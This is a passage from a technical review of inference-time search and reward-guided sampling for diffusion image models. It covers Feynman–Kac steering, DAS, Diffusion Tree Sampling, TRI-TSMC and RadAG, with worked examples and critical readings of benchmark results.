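With about 9% of the computation, PixArt-Σ with search beats FLUX.1-dev on the grader and equals it on CLIPScore and ImageReward. *CachedSearch* (2026), which applies search to video, cites this as a 0.6-billion-parameter model outperforming a 12-billion-parameter one with modest search. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the appendix gives PixArt-Σ the same grade of 84.67 without any search, so it was already ahead of FLUX.1-dev on the grader. Search closed the gap on CLIPScore and ImageReward, but both scores were part of the ensemble that guided the search.

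Without search, the grader rated accuracy to the prompt at 89.35 for the large model, FLUX.1-dev, and 84.60 for the small model, PixArt-Σ. Search raised PixArt-Σ's rating to 87.88 after 4 iterations and 89.30 after 64, still just below FLUX.1-dev's rating without search. PixArt-Σ got its higher overall grade mainly from its ratings for originality and emotional resonance.

The 9% also looks too low. Ma and colleagues warn that their compute figures are approximate. The grade of 85.62 came from four search iterations, and if the compute for one picture is 0.06, four candidates should need 0.24. The timings from Xie and colleagues suggest an even higher figure. PixArt-Σ took 2.7 seconds per picture and FLUX.1-dev took 23, so four pictures from the small model would take 47% as long as one from the large model. That is still a saving, but a much smaller one than the 9% compute figure suggests.

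Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*, criticise most studies of this kind for not counting the verifier's compute. On an H100 graphics card, Riise and colleagues measured 14 milliseconds per picture for CLIPScore, 19 for the aesthetic predictor and 25 for ImageReward. The omission matters little in this case, because scoring four candidates with all three would take about a quarter of a second, compared with 11 seconds to generate them. LLaVA-OneVision took 500 milliseconds per picture, which would add about two seconds, and used 15.3 GB of memory.

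The balance changes with faster generators such as SANA-Sprint, which can produce a picture in a single step. Bucciarelli and colleagues found that generating one candidate with it and checking that candidate with a standard vision-language verifier took 277 milliseconds. When the verifier read the generator's compressed image directly, the total fell to 138 milliseconds, so about half the time had gone into decoding the picture and encoding it again. They also note that commercial services often return at most four pictures per prompt, far fewer than the 96 candidates in the DrawBench experiment.

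A small model also has to be good enough for search to make up for its size. On ImageNet, Ma and colleagues found that SiT-L with search could beat the larger SiT-XL without it when the compute budget was small, but the much weaker SiT-B gained too little from search to catch up. Yu and colleagues add that search helps less when a model has already been trained on human preferences, though it can still help. Ma and colleagues raised the PickScore of a preference-trained SDXL from 22.54 to 23.54 by searching with an ensemble that included PickScore.

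Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison within one family of models. On GenEval, their 1.6-billion-parameter SANA with search scored higher than the 4.8-billion-parameter version without it. The older 1.6-billion-parameter SANA generates about four pictures in the time the larger model takes to generate one. At that speed, search with the smaller model saves time only if it uses fewer than about four candidates. The judge, a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model, adds about 18% to the computation for each picture SANA generates.

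That judge is close to an oracle verifier. Xie and colleagues trained it on GenEval-style prompts, with labels from GenEval's own scoring program, although they excluded the benchmark's actual prompts. The judge may therefore have learned the errors of GenEval's object detector, and some of the gain could come from images that the detector wrongly scores as correct.

Riise and colleagues claim that Infinity-2B with beam search beats FLUX.1-dev with search in every category of T2I-CompBench. But they compare it with the results FLUX.1-dev achieved with a verifier ensemble, not its better results with ImageReward. Against the ImageReward results, Infinity-2B scores slightly lower on numeracy (0.67 against 0.68), ties on colour and leads in the other four categories. Its scores for spatial relations and numeracy also come from searches with a different verifier, LLaVA-OneVision, so some of its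 advantage may come from the verifier instead of the generator.

Searching with a suitable verifier can also find images that a weaker one would miss. On GenEval's position prompts, best-of-8 with ImageReward barely helped Stable Diffusion 1.4. For the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.5, the specialised verifier from Xie and colleagues and a much larger search raised the score from 4 to 75 out of 100. The model could therefore produce correct layouts, at least by GenEval's standard, for most of these prompts, but only rarely. For their largest model, Xie and colleagues generated 2,048 candidates per prompt, which would take more than two hours on one A100 at the speed they report.

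## Feynman–Kac steering: resampling a group of partial images

Feynman–Kac steering develops a group of partial images together, while best-of-N develops its candidates separately. Every so often, Feynman–Kac steering copies the promising images and drops some of the weak ones, so several candidates usually survive, whereas CoDe keeps only one at each selection. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) report in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* that a small image model steered with the Feynman–Kac method follows prompts better than a fine-tuned model three times its size. They measured a large gain in faithfulness, but plain best-of-N achieves most of it.

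### One round of resampling

The method is a form of sequential Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that approach a difficult distribution in stages. Each partial image is a *particle*. For a prompt c and k particles, the sampler works as follows:

1. Draw k pictures of pure noise.
2. Run the base model's ordinary sampler on each one until the next checkpoint.
3. Score the clean estimate of each particle and turn the score into a weight, called its *potential*.
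4. Draw k particles from the group with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their potentials.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the images are finished.

Suppose four particles have rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, the reward weight λ is 2, and the potential is exp(λr).

| Reward | Potential | Probability per draw | Expected copies | Chance of disappearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.49 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 70% |
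| 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 6.05 | 0.34 | 1.37 | 19% |
| 1.0 | 7.39 | 0.42 | 1.67 | 11% |

The weakest particle survives 30% of the time, which is useful when its early clean estimate was inaccurate, but the strongest particle is lost by chance 11% of the time.

The *effective sample size* measures how evenly the weight is spread. It is 1/Σp², where the p are the probabilities in the table, and it ranges from 1, when one particle has all the weight, to k, when all are equal. Here it is about 3.1. Many implementations resample only when it falls below k/2 and otherwise carry the weights forward, so they would not resample this group. The appendix by Singhal and colleagues reverses this rule, presumably through a misprint, since the reversed rule would skip resampling when the weights are most uneven.

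Like CoDe, the method needs a sampler that adds fresh noise, or the copies would stay identical.

### Choosing the potentials

Resampling multiplies the base model's probability of each denoising path by the potentials along that path. For the finished images to follow the reward-tilted distribution, the potentials must satisfy

G_T · G_{T−1} · … · G_0 = exp(λ r(x₀, c))

Any potentials that meet this condition give the right distribution as k grows without limit. With four particles the choice matters a great deal. Singhal and colleagues compare three, where r_t is the reward of the clean estimate at step t:

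- The difference potential, exp(λ(r_t − r_{t+1})), favours particles whose score has just risen. The intermediate scores cancel in the product, apart from the score of the starting noise, which is nearly the same for every particle.
- The max potential, exp(λ · the highest r so far), favours particles that have scored well at any point.
- The sum potential, exp(λ · the total of all r so far), favours particles that have scored well for a long time.

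The max and sum potentials count the same reward repeatedly, so the last potential has to divide out the excess. For example, suppose particles A and B both finish with a reward of 0.9, but A scores 0.9 at all three checkpoints while B scores 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The table gives A's weight divided by B's at each checkpoint, with λ = 2 and a score of 0 for the starting noise.

| Potential | Early | Middle | Finished | Product |
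|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | 4.95 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Max | 4.95 | 2.23 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Sum | 4.95 | 11.02 | 0.02 | 1 |

All the products are 1 because the two finished images should have equal weight. But under the max and sum potentials, B has probably been dropped before the correction in its favour is applied. The difference potential instead penalises particles that reach the maximum score early, because ImageReward's scores in these experiments run from −2 to 2 and a particle already at 2 can't rise any further in later rounds.

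The max potential gave the highest GenEval scores for every model in the comparison, and the main image results use it. The description of those experiments does not mention the final correction. The sampler also returns the highest-scoring particle instead of a random one. Both choices favour reward over accurate sampling, so in practice the method searches for a good image, and λ no longer has its exact meaning.

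How well the sampler scores partial images may matter more than the choice of potential. In an ImageNet experiment, Singhal and colleagues used four particles, with gradient guidance at each step, to steer an unconditional model towards a given class. When an ordinary classifier scored the clean estimates, the target class had an average probability of 0.59 with the difference potential and 0.65 with the max potential. A classifier trained on noisy images raised both figures to 0.88, but it also supplied the gradients, so better resampling weights account for only part of the gain.

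### How the particles lose variety

A larger λ concentrates the copies on fewer parents. At λ = 10, the two best particles in the first example together have 99.5% of the probability, and the effective sample size falls to 1.7. Repeated resampling has the same effect even when rewards are equal. With four equally weighted particles, any two have a one-in-four chance of copying the same parent in each round, and a 76% chance of sharing an ancestor after five rounds. Stepwise selection is the extreme case, since after each step every particle descends from the one selected.

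Singhal and colleagues measured the loss of diversity on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with four particles and five rounds of resampling. They calculated diversity as the average squared distance between the CLIP vectors of the finished images.

| Sampler | Mean ImageReward | Best ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent images | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.318 |
| Steering, λ = 1 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.164 |
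| Steering, λ = 10 | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.087 |

Strong steering raises the mean by 0.52 but the best image by only 0.12, because the finished images are so alike that choosing among them adds little. With mild steering (λ = 1), the best image is slightly worse than the best of four independent ones, so mild steering doesn't help someone who wants a single picture, though it might help someone who wants four good ones.

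The timing of the resampling rounds also matters. An alternative schedule put nearly all of them in the first 30 of the 100 steps, when clean estimates are least reliable. With λ = 10, this schedule's best ImageReward on SDXL was 1.19, compared with 1.30 for evenly spaced rounds and 1.24 for best-of-4. Early rounds do give copies more time to diverge. Doubling the number of denoising steps has a similar effect, according to Singhal and colleagues, but doubles the denoiser calls.

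### The GenEval experiment

The main experiment used ImageReward as the target reward, λ = 10, 100 denoising steps and five rounds of scoring. Steering with k = 4 makes the same number of denoiser calls as best-of-4 but 20 reward queries instead of 4. The table shows the best particle's scores, with GenEval out of 100 and HPSv2 as a held-out score. SDXL-DPO is a version of SDXL fine-tuned on pairs of images ranked by people. Times are for one A100 graphics card, and the best-of-4 times cover only the generation of four images.

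| Model and sampler | GenEval | ImageReward | HPSv2 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 44.8 | 0.19 | 0.245 | 2.4 |
| with best-of-4 | 52.4 | 0.74 | 0.265 | 7.3 |
| with steering, k = 4 | 54.6 | 0.90 | 0.263 | 8.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51.0 | 0.37 | 0.253 | 4.6 |
| with best-of-4 | 61.7 | 0.89 | 0.263 | 15.6 |
| with steering, k = 3 | 59.9 | 0.86 | 0.265 | not given |
| with steering, k = 4 | 62.9 | 1.01 | 0.268 | 17.4 |
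| SDXL | 55.7 | 0.87 | 0.289 | 11.5 |
| with best-of-4 | 63.5 | 1.24 | 0.296 | 42.3 |
| with steering, k = 4 | 64.9 | 1.30 | 0.302 | 43.5 |
| SDXL-DPO | 58.1 | 0.86 | 0.296 | not given |

Steering raises GenEval scores by 9 to 12 points, far more than chance could explain. Best-of-4 alone achieves 77% to 97% of that gain, a range that includes Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is not in the table. Steering scores 0.3 to 2.2 points higher than best-of-4 in all four comparisons, but these differences are within the random error of a 553-prompt benchmark. Steering has a clearer advantage over best-of-4 on ImageReward, the score it optimises.

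There is no trade-off between reward and faithfulness here, and one was unlikely because ImageReward takes the prompt as input. GenEval shares few components with ImageReward, so the gain probably reflects real improvement despite the benchmark's known errors. The experiment can't show how resampling would affect faithfulness with a reward that doesn't depend on the prompt.

The comparison between model sizes is less reliable. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has about 0.9 billion parameters and SDXL has 2.6 billion. With k = 3, the smaller model beats SDXL-DPO by 1.8 points, again within random error, and with k = 4 by a more convincing 4.8 points. But best-of-4 also puts it 3.6 points ahead, so ImageReward explains more of the result than resampling does. The fine-tuned models were also weak baselines. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 fine-tuned for prompt alignment scored 43.7, slightly below its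 base model's 44.1. Singhal and colleagues add that k = 2 is enough to beat the fine-tuned models.

The paper states that k = 3 needs fewer FLOPs and less time than the fine-tuned SDXL. For k = 4, it reports 9.1 seconds on two graphics cards, compared with 11.5 seconds for SDXL. On one card, steering the smaller model with k = 4 took 17.4 seconds, about 50% longer than generating an ordinary SDXL image. Interpolating between the timings for k = 1 and k = 4 suggests about 13 seconds for k = 3. Steering may save FLOPs, but it was not faster on the same hardware.

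Fine-tuning and steering also work together. Steering SDXL-DPO raised its GenEval score to 67.6, the highest in the paper.

Gradient guidance, by contrast, raised reward but improved prompt faithfulness only slightly. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, following ImageReward's gradient for a single image raised ImageReward by 0.48 and GenEval by only 1 point, while best-of-4 raised them by 0.55 and nearly 8 points. Adding gradients to the particles raised ImageReward from 0.90 to 1.29 and GenEval from 54 to 56, but increased sampling time from 8.1 to 55 seconds. The obvious explanation is that gradients partly exploit ImageReward's errors, although the two scores come from different sets of prompts.

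Resampling has a larger advantage over best-of-N when the target is rare. Singhal and colleagues also steered a text diffusion model towards toxic language, which it produced in 0.4% of samples without steering. Best-of-8 raised the share to 5%, and steering with eight particles raised it to 25%. The shares were 8% and 30% according to a held-out classifier. Stable Diffusion already gets about half of GenEval's prompts right, so four independent attempts often include a good image, and resampling helps less.

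### Phasing in the reward: DAS

Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, address the unreliable early scores directly. Their method, DAS (Diffusion Alignment as Sampling), phases the reward in gradually, a technique called *tempering*. At step t the particles aim for the distribution

π_t(x_t) ∝ p_t(x_t) · exp(s_t λ r(x̂₀))

where p_t is the base model's distribution of noisy images and s_t rises from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished image. After n steps, s is (1 + γ)ⁿ − 1. If γ is 0.007, for example, the reward has 19% of its full weight after 25 steps, 42% after 50 and 100% after 100.

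DAS also moves each particle along the gradient of the reward, scaled by s, before it weights the particles. This brings more of them into high-reward regions, but the weights then have to correct for the push:

w = exp(λ[s_{t−1} r(x̂₀(x_{t−1})) − s_t r(x̂₀(x_t))]) · p(x_{t−1} | x_t) / m(x_{t−1} | x_t)

Here p and m are the step's probability densities under the base sampler and under guidance. If guidance shifts the step by δ, log(p/m) averages −‖δ‖²/(2σ_t²), the negative of the step's contribution to the bound on KL divergence. A particle thus gains weight only if its reward rises by more than the penalty for leaving the base model, a check that ordinary gradient guidance lacks.

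Kim and colleagues prove that DAS samples the tilted distribution exactly in the limit of infinitely many particles, and that tempering never increases their upper bound on the variance of DAS's estimates. A smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller variance, especially with few particles, so the case for DAS depends on the experiments.

Kim and colleagues ran those experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with either the aesthetic predictor or PickScore as the target reward and HPSv2 and ImageReward as held-out scores. DAS matched or exceeded the target rewards of two fine-tuning methods, DDPO and AlignProp. Its held-out scores and diversity stayed close to those of the gradient methods DPS, FreeDoM and MPGD, which raised the target reward less. ImageReward is the more useful check, because HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor all build on CLIP. When they optimised CLIPScore and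 the aesthetic score together, DAS also reached combinations of the two that the other methods did not.

The title's claim to avoid over-optimisation is too general. Kim and colleagues attribute the result to sampling from the tilted distribution instead of maximising the reward, but the tilted distribution also favours any image that the reward model overrates. In the earlier three-image example, exact sampling at λ = 3 produced the unfaithful image 86% of the time. Accurate sampling prevents a method from overshooting its target distribution, but the quality of that target depends on the reward and the choice of λ.

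DAS needs no training, but each particle needs the same long backward pass as DPS. Singhal and colleagues measured 55 seconds for four particles with gradients, which is a reasonable guide to DAS's running time on Stable Diffusion 1.5. One ordinary image takes 2.4 seconds.

### Reusing finished images: Diffusion Tree Sampling

Resampling discards what it learns. A particle that disappears early takes its score with it, and the next run starts from nothing. Diffusion Tree Sampling, from Jain and colleagues, stores every partial image in a tree whose branches are alternative denoising steps. It repeats four operations:

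1. Start at the root and move down the tree, choosing each branch with probability proportional to exp(λv), where v is its current estimated value.
2. On reaching a partial image with room for another branch, create one with a fresh denoising step.
3. Denoise the new partial image to the end, and add the whole path to the tree.
4. Score the finished image and update the value of every partial image above it.

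The update takes an exponential average of the branches' values, v = (1/λ) · log(mean of exp(λv) over the branches). With λ = 2 and two branches worth 0.2 and 1.0, it gives 0.75, while the ordinary average is 0.6. The higher-value branch counts for more, so one good continuation can make a partial image worth returning to.

The method scores only finished images, so it never relies on a blurred estimate of the clean image. Its early values are poor because each is based on only one or two finished images, but they improve with every pass. In the limit, the samples follow the tilted distribution exactly. Diffusion Tree Search, a variant for finding a single good image, chooses branches greedily instead of at random.

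Jain and colleagues report that, on small images of digits and objects (MNIST and CIFAR-10), the sampling version matched the FID of the best competing method with up to 10 times less compute. In text-to-image generation, the search version matched best-of-N with up to 5 times less compute. The savings in running time may be smaller, because each pass depends on values from earlier passes, whereas best-of-N can generate all its candidates in one batch. The method suits a user who keeps requesting images for the same prompt and reward, since a new prompt needs a new tree.

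### Learning where to look: the trust-region method

Ordinary sequential Monte Carlo moves particles with the base model and scores them only afterwards. *Twisted* sequential Monte Carlo changes the steps, using a function that predicts how much reward a partial image can still reach. The ideal twisting function is E[exp(λ r(x₀, c)) | x_t], the exponential of λ times the value function. With it, every particle would have the same weight, and resampling would be unnecessary.

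Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, learn an approximation for each prompt. Their method, TRI-TSMC, first runs four particles and computes a weight for each complete path. It then trains a small network to make the high-weight paths more likely, and runs four more particles with the network's correction δ_θ added to the noise at every step:

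x_{t−1} = μ(x_t, t) + σ_t · (ε + δ_θ(x_t, t))

Four paths provide very little training data, and one with a large weight could dominate. A *trust region* limits the change by raising the weights to a power τ between 0 and 1. In the first example, τ = 0.2 turns the weights for λ = 10 into those for λ = 2. τ is set so that the reweighted paths diverge from the original ones by at most a fixed amount, 0.05 nats on Stable Diffusion 1.5. For the four rewards in the first example, this limit corresponds to a λ of only about 1.

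The next table compares the methods at eight complete paths per prompt, with ImageReward as the target. The results are averages over three random seeds.

| Base model | Sampler | ImageReward | GenEval | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | none | 0.23 | 42.8 | 0.246 |
| | Best-of-8 | 0.95 | 67.0 | 0.276 |
| | Feynman–Kac steering | 0.93 | 63.0 | 0.270 |
| | TRI-TSMC | 0.98 | 60.1 | 0.270 |
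| SDXL | none | 0.75 | 55.1 | 0.282 |
| | Best-of-8 | 1.20 | 81.1 | 0.301 |
| | Feynman–Kac steering | 1.24 | 72.3 | 0.298 |
| | TRI-TSMC | 1.28 | 66.0 | 0.300 |

TRI-TSMC has the highest target reward on both models and the lowest GenEval score of the three guided methods. Its GenEval score is 7 points below that of best-of-8 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 15 points below on SDXL. Wang and colleagues conclude that the higher reward brings no large drop in prompt faithfulness, but this is true only compared with the base model or, on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with Feynman–Kac steering.

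The GenEval scores should be read with caution, however, because best-of-4 on SDXL scores 73.2 in these experiments but 63.5 in those of Singhal and colleagues, and Gourabathina and colleagues obtained 63.0 with the same reward. Wang and colleagues may have counted a prompt as correct if any of the final images passed, which could explain the higher score. This would favour best-of-8, which ends with eight varied images, over TRI-TSMC, which ends with four similar ones. The ranking would then reflect a loss of variety more than a loss of faithfulness in the chosen image.

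The equal budget also counts only complete paths and omits the 200 training updates for each prompt, which use a small network but still take time. On this evidence, the added complexity is hard to justify for a gain of 0.03 to 0.08 in ImageReward over best-of-8.

Particle steering can also over-optimise a reward without using gradients. Wang and colleagues used 48 particles to steer a text diffusion model towards low perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns high probability. With Qwen2.5 as the language model, perplexity fell from 104 to 10, but some of the selected texts were strings of broken words and repeated years. Adding a reward for grammatical acceptability raised the acceptability score from 0.56 to 0.74, while perplexity rose only to 11.7.

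### When exact sampling is possible

The guarantees for all these methods assume unlimited computation, so they don't show how many particles are enough. Weighting only the finished images takes roughly e^D samples, where D is the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the base model. For 12 nats, this is about 160,000 images. Sequential Monte Carlo aims to reduce this number by splitting the work into stages. Four stages of 3 nats each would need only about 20 particles per stage. But this works only if the intermediate scores lead towards the right images, and for some rewards no efficient method can find scores that do.

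Very simple rewards already show where the boundary lies. Suppose the reward is linear, r(x) = b · x, such as the average brightness of an image. Write a noisy image as x_t = a·x₀ + s·ε, with a = √ᾱ_t and s = √(1 − ᾱ_t). The probability of x₀ given x_t then contains the factor exp(a x_t · x₀ / s²), and the tilt multiplies it by exp(λ b · x₀). The two combine as though the noisy image had been x_t + (λs²/a) b. The clean estimate for the tilted distribution is therefore

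x̂₀,tilted(x_t) = x̂₀(x_t + (λs²/a) b)

An exact denoiser for the base model is also exact for every linear tilt once its input is shifted, so sampling needs one particle and no extra denoiser calls. A real network may be inaccurate if the shift takes its input far outside the training data.

A quadratic reward that favours extremes is also manageable if it depends on only a few directions. An example is the squared difference in brightness between the left and right halves of an image, which is high when either half is much brighter. For λr(x) = ½(v · x)², a standard identity gives

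exp(½(v · x)²) = E_z[exp(z v · x)], with z drawn from a standard normal distribution

The tilted distribution is therefore a mixture of linear tilts. A sampler can choose z with the right probability and then apply the linear method with z·v in place of λb. Finding the probabilities is a one-dimensional problem, which the sampler can solve using samples at neighbouring values of z. With m directions, it must choose m such numbers jointly, and the compute needed to search a grid grows exponentially with m.

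Reversing the sign gives a very different problem, because the reward −(v · x)² is highest when v · x is as close as possible to zero. Suppose the base model produces n independent values, each −1 or +1 with equal probability, so that its exact denoiser is a one-line formula. If v consists of whole numbers, a reward of zero means that the signs split those numbers into two groups with equal sums. With λ = n, every balanced choice of signs has a weight of 1, and every unbalanced choice has a weight of at most e^(−n). There are at most 2ⁿ unbalanced choices, so their total weight is at most (2/e)ⁿ, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷ for n = 50. An accurate sampler would therefore almost always return an equal split if one existed.

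Finding such a split is the number partitioning problem, which is NP-complete. So no algorithm can sample every tilt of this kind efficiently unless all problems in NP have efficient randomised solutions. This holds even though the base model is trivial and the reward depends on a single direction. It is a worst-case result that requires numbers with very many digits, and it doesn't imply that ordinary image rewards are this hard. But it rules out any general guarantee that a moderate number of particles will be enough.

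## RadAG and other ways to follow the reward gradient at lower cost

Gradient guidance works on one image at a time, so it doesn't need a group of particles. Its extra compute comes from the backward pass at every denoising step. Several methods from 2026 shorten this pass, gain more reward from it or avoid it. RadAG (reward-adversarial attention guidance), from November 2026, sends the gradient back through only the last few blocks of the generator.

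### Where the time goes

In a flow model, the clean estimate is x̂₀ = x_t − t·v(x_t, t, c), where v is the predicted velocity, and a decoder turns x̂₀ into pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient that DPS follows is

∇_{x_t} r = (I − t·J_v)ᵀ · J_Dᵀ · ∇r

Here ∇r is the change in reward per pixel, and J_D and J_v are the derivatives of the decoder and the generator. The backward pass works from right to left, through the reward model, then the decoder, then the whole generator.

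In *RadAG*, Jeon and Kim (2026) timed each stage of DPS on FLUX.2-klein-4B, a model that makes a 512 × 512 image in four steps. An image took 2.75 seconds, compared with 0.61 without guidance. The generator's forward passes took 0.52 seconds, decoding and scoring took 0.50, backpropagation through the reward model and decoder took 0.48, and backpropagation through the generator took 1.13. This last stage is so slow partly because the program discards intermediate results to save memory and then has to recalculate them. On the larger 9B version, backpropagation through the generator took half of the total time.

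### Repeated steps and a shortcut

Universal Guidance and FreeDoM strengthen DPS by repeating its guided steps. After a step, they add noise to return the picture to its earlier noise level, then denoise it again with a new gradient. Universal Guidance can repeat every step and also adjusts the clean estimate directly, while FreeDoM repeats only the steps within a chosen range of noise levels. Repeating every step k times multiplies the number of forward and backward passes by k.

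In *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) found that generating four Stable Diffusion 1.5 images took 58 seconds with Universal Guidance and 7 seconds without guidance. Universal Guidance also raised peak memory from 8.9 to 28.2 GiB. FreeDoM's repetitions added less time and clearly increased the reward in Jeon and Kim's experiments. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, FreeDoM reached a PickScore of 25.59 in 17.1 seconds per image, while DPS reached 23.31 in 10.3 seconds.

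MPGD instead leaves the generator out of the backward pass. It computes the reward gradient only with respect to the clean estimate, moves that estimate towards higher reward and continues sampling from there. This amounts to dropping J_v from the formula above, so the update does not account for how the generator's prediction would change with x_t. In the CoDe paper's aesthetic test, MPGD gained less reward than the other two methods.

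### How RadAG shortens the backward pass

FLUX.2-klein-4B is a transformer with 25 blocks. It represents a 512 × 512 picture as 1,024 image tokens and processes them together with 512 text tokens. In the attention layer of each block, every token draws information from the others. A softmax turns each row of a table of numbers, the *attention logits* S, into weights that sum to one. These weights determine how much each token draws on each of the others.

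RadAG uses the logits of a single late block, the 22nd. Each denoising step works as follows:

1. Run the generator on x_t to predict the velocity v, and save the input to the 22nd block.
2. Form the clean estimate, decode it and score it with the reward model.
3. Send the gradient back through the reward model, the decoder and the last four blocks, and stop at the logits S. Call the result g.
4. Subtract from each row of g its mean over the image tokens and rescale, which gives g̃. Then move the logits in the direction that lowers the reward: S_adv = S − αg̃.
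5. Rerun the last four blocks from the saved input with S_adv in place of S. This gives a deliberately worse prediction, v_adv.
6. Move away from the worse prediction:

x_{t′} = x_t + (t′ − t) · [v + w(v − v_adv)], with t′ < t

The last formula is classifier-free guidance with v_adv in place of the prediction for an empty caption. Earlier methods such as PAG and SEG also extrapolate away from a prediction made with damaged attention, but they damage it by a fixed rule. PAG, for example, makes each image token ignore all the other image tokens. The rule doesn't depend on the reward, so these methods can't steer towards a particular one.

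The argument that RadAG raises the reward takes three lines. Let R(v) be the reward of the clean estimate computed from v, and let J be the derivative of v with respect to the logits. For small α,

v_adv ≈ v − αJg̃

v + w(v − v_adv) ≈ v + wαJg̃

R(v + w(v − v_adv)) − R(v) ≈ wα⟨g, g̃⟩

The last line uses the chain rule again, g = Jᵀ∇R. Since g̃ is g with its row means removed, multiplied by a positive factor, ⟨g, g̃⟩ is never negative. The guided prediction therefore gains w times as much reward as the worse prediction loses.

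This guarantee holds only for very small changes, and RadAG makes large ones. Jeon and Kim chose α = 5 and w = 1 for the 4B model, and raising a logit by 5 multiplies that token's share relative to the others by e⁵, or about 148. To test how much the neglected terms can matter, they compared RadAG, which extrapolates away from a worse prediction, with a version that moves the logits in the direction that raises the reward and extrapolates towards the better prediction. The two updates are the same to first order. They scored almost the same on FLUX.2-klein-4B, but on SDXL, extrapolating away from the worse prediction gave a PickScore of 24.57 and a CLIPScore of 26.26, while extrapolating towards the better one gave only 22.94 and 25.00. The derivation explains why the method might work, but experiments are needed to show that it does.

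### The test on 5,000 prompts

Jeon and Kim guided FLUX.2-klein-4B with PickScore on 5,000 COCO captions. All methods used the same captions and starting noise, and tuning used 100 other captions. The comparison includes NoiseTilt, which applies the gradient through the random noise, and stepwise selection with five candidates. The times come from a separate run on 1,000 prompts, except the unguided model's, which comes from an ablation. CLIPScore is the cosine similarity times 100.

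| Method | PickScore (target) | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 22.89 | 26.46 | 1.07 | 0.61 |
| DPS | 23.03 | 26.51 | 1.09 | 2.75 |
| Stepwise selection | 23.39 | 26.71 | 1.14 | 4.93 |
| FreeDoM | 24.21 | 26.66 | 1.11 | not given |
| NoiseTilt | 24.95 | 26.60 | 1.16 | 3.29 |
| RadAG | 25.29 | 26.77 | 1.20 | 1.91 |

RadAG has the highest value in every score column and takes 30% less time than DPS. In the ablation, which also used 1,000 prompts, it raised the time per image from 0.61 to 1.86 seconds, which is fast for a gradient method but three times as long as ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling could produce up to three complete images in that time, but the comparison doesn't include picking the best of three. Stepwise selection gained only 0.50 in PickScore with five candidates per step, so picking the best of three complete images would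 probably not match RadAG's gain of 2.40.

That gain may overstate how much people would prefer the guided images. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 2.40 in PickScore implies that people would choose the guided image 92% of the time. ImageReward, which was trained on similar human choices but did not guide the sampling, rose by 0.12, which implies 53%. Both percentages are rough because they apply the average gain to every prompt, but the gap between them suggests that much of the rise in PickScore comes from features that raise scores only on PickScore and similar models. HPSv2 also rose clearly, from 0.296 to 0.321, but it is too similar to PickScore to be a strong check.

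Prompt faithfulness did not fall. CLIPScore rose by 0.3, which is probably more than chance with 5,000 shared prompts, but the change is small and the experiment includes no test like GenEval.

RadAG cut the generator's backward pass from 1.13 to 0.19 seconds and added 0.10 seconds for rerunning the last four blocks. Decoding and scoring, including their backward passes, still took 0.96 seconds, half of RadAG's total. Peak memory for a batch of four was slightly higher than with DPS, at 35.8 GiB compared with 35.1. Stopping the gradient earlier in the network, with 13 blocks to rerun, was slower at 2.45 seconds and also gave a lower PickScore of 24.51.

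A variant called RadAG+ extrapolates the output of the attention layer as well as the final prediction, and uses the unguided prediction to estimate the noise in the picture. It raised PickScore to 25.83 and took about 5% more time, but CLIPScore fell from 26.77 to 26.69.

### When scores move in opposite directions

In one case in Jeon and Kim's ablation, PickScore and CLIPScore did not rise together, although both take the prompt as input. The ablation applied RadAG, with PickScore as the reward, to different parts of the attention table.

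| Attention that RadAG changes | PickScore | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.89 | 26.42 |
| Image tokens drawing on image tokens | 25.17 | 26.76 |
| Text tokens drawing on image tokens | 23.36 | 26.49 |
| Text tokens drawing on text tokens | 23.14 | 26.55 |
| Image tokens drawing on text tokens | 22.67 | 27.02 |

Changing how the image draws on the text raised CLIPScore the most but lowered PickScore, even though the update followed PickScore's gradient. The first-order argument therefore fails again at a practical step size. Because of this result, RadAG changes only the attention to image tokens, which favours PickScore. If CLIPScore measures faithfulness accurately for these images, the discarded option was more faithful to the prompt. PAG and SEG also traded PickScore for CLIPScore in the main test. They had the two highest CLIPScores of any method, 26.96 and 26.94, while their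 PickScores fell to 22.37 and 21.74.

When the target was the aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, FreeDoM raised the aesthetic score of FLUX.2-klein-4B from 5.29 to 6.15 but lowered ImageReward from 1.07 to 1.03. The same happened with the 9B model. RadAG reached an aesthetic score of 6.52 on the 4B model and raised ImageReward slightly, to 1.11, so a higher aesthetic score does not have to lower ImageReward. Greater visual appeal could still offset a loss of prompt faithfulness in the ImageReward score, and Jeon and Kim give no CLIPScores for the aesthetic runs.

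RadAG's video experiment has the plainest trade-off. To make clips loop smoothly, the reward was higher when their first and last frames matched. On the video model Wan 2.1, RadAG took 561 seconds per clip, compared with 1,911 for Frame Guidance, which follows the gradient through the whole generator up to seven times per step. RadAG matched the frames better, but both methods slightly lowered the match with the prompt and cut motion to less than half the amount in unguided clips, which is an easy way to make two frames alike.

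### Generators on which RadAG saves less

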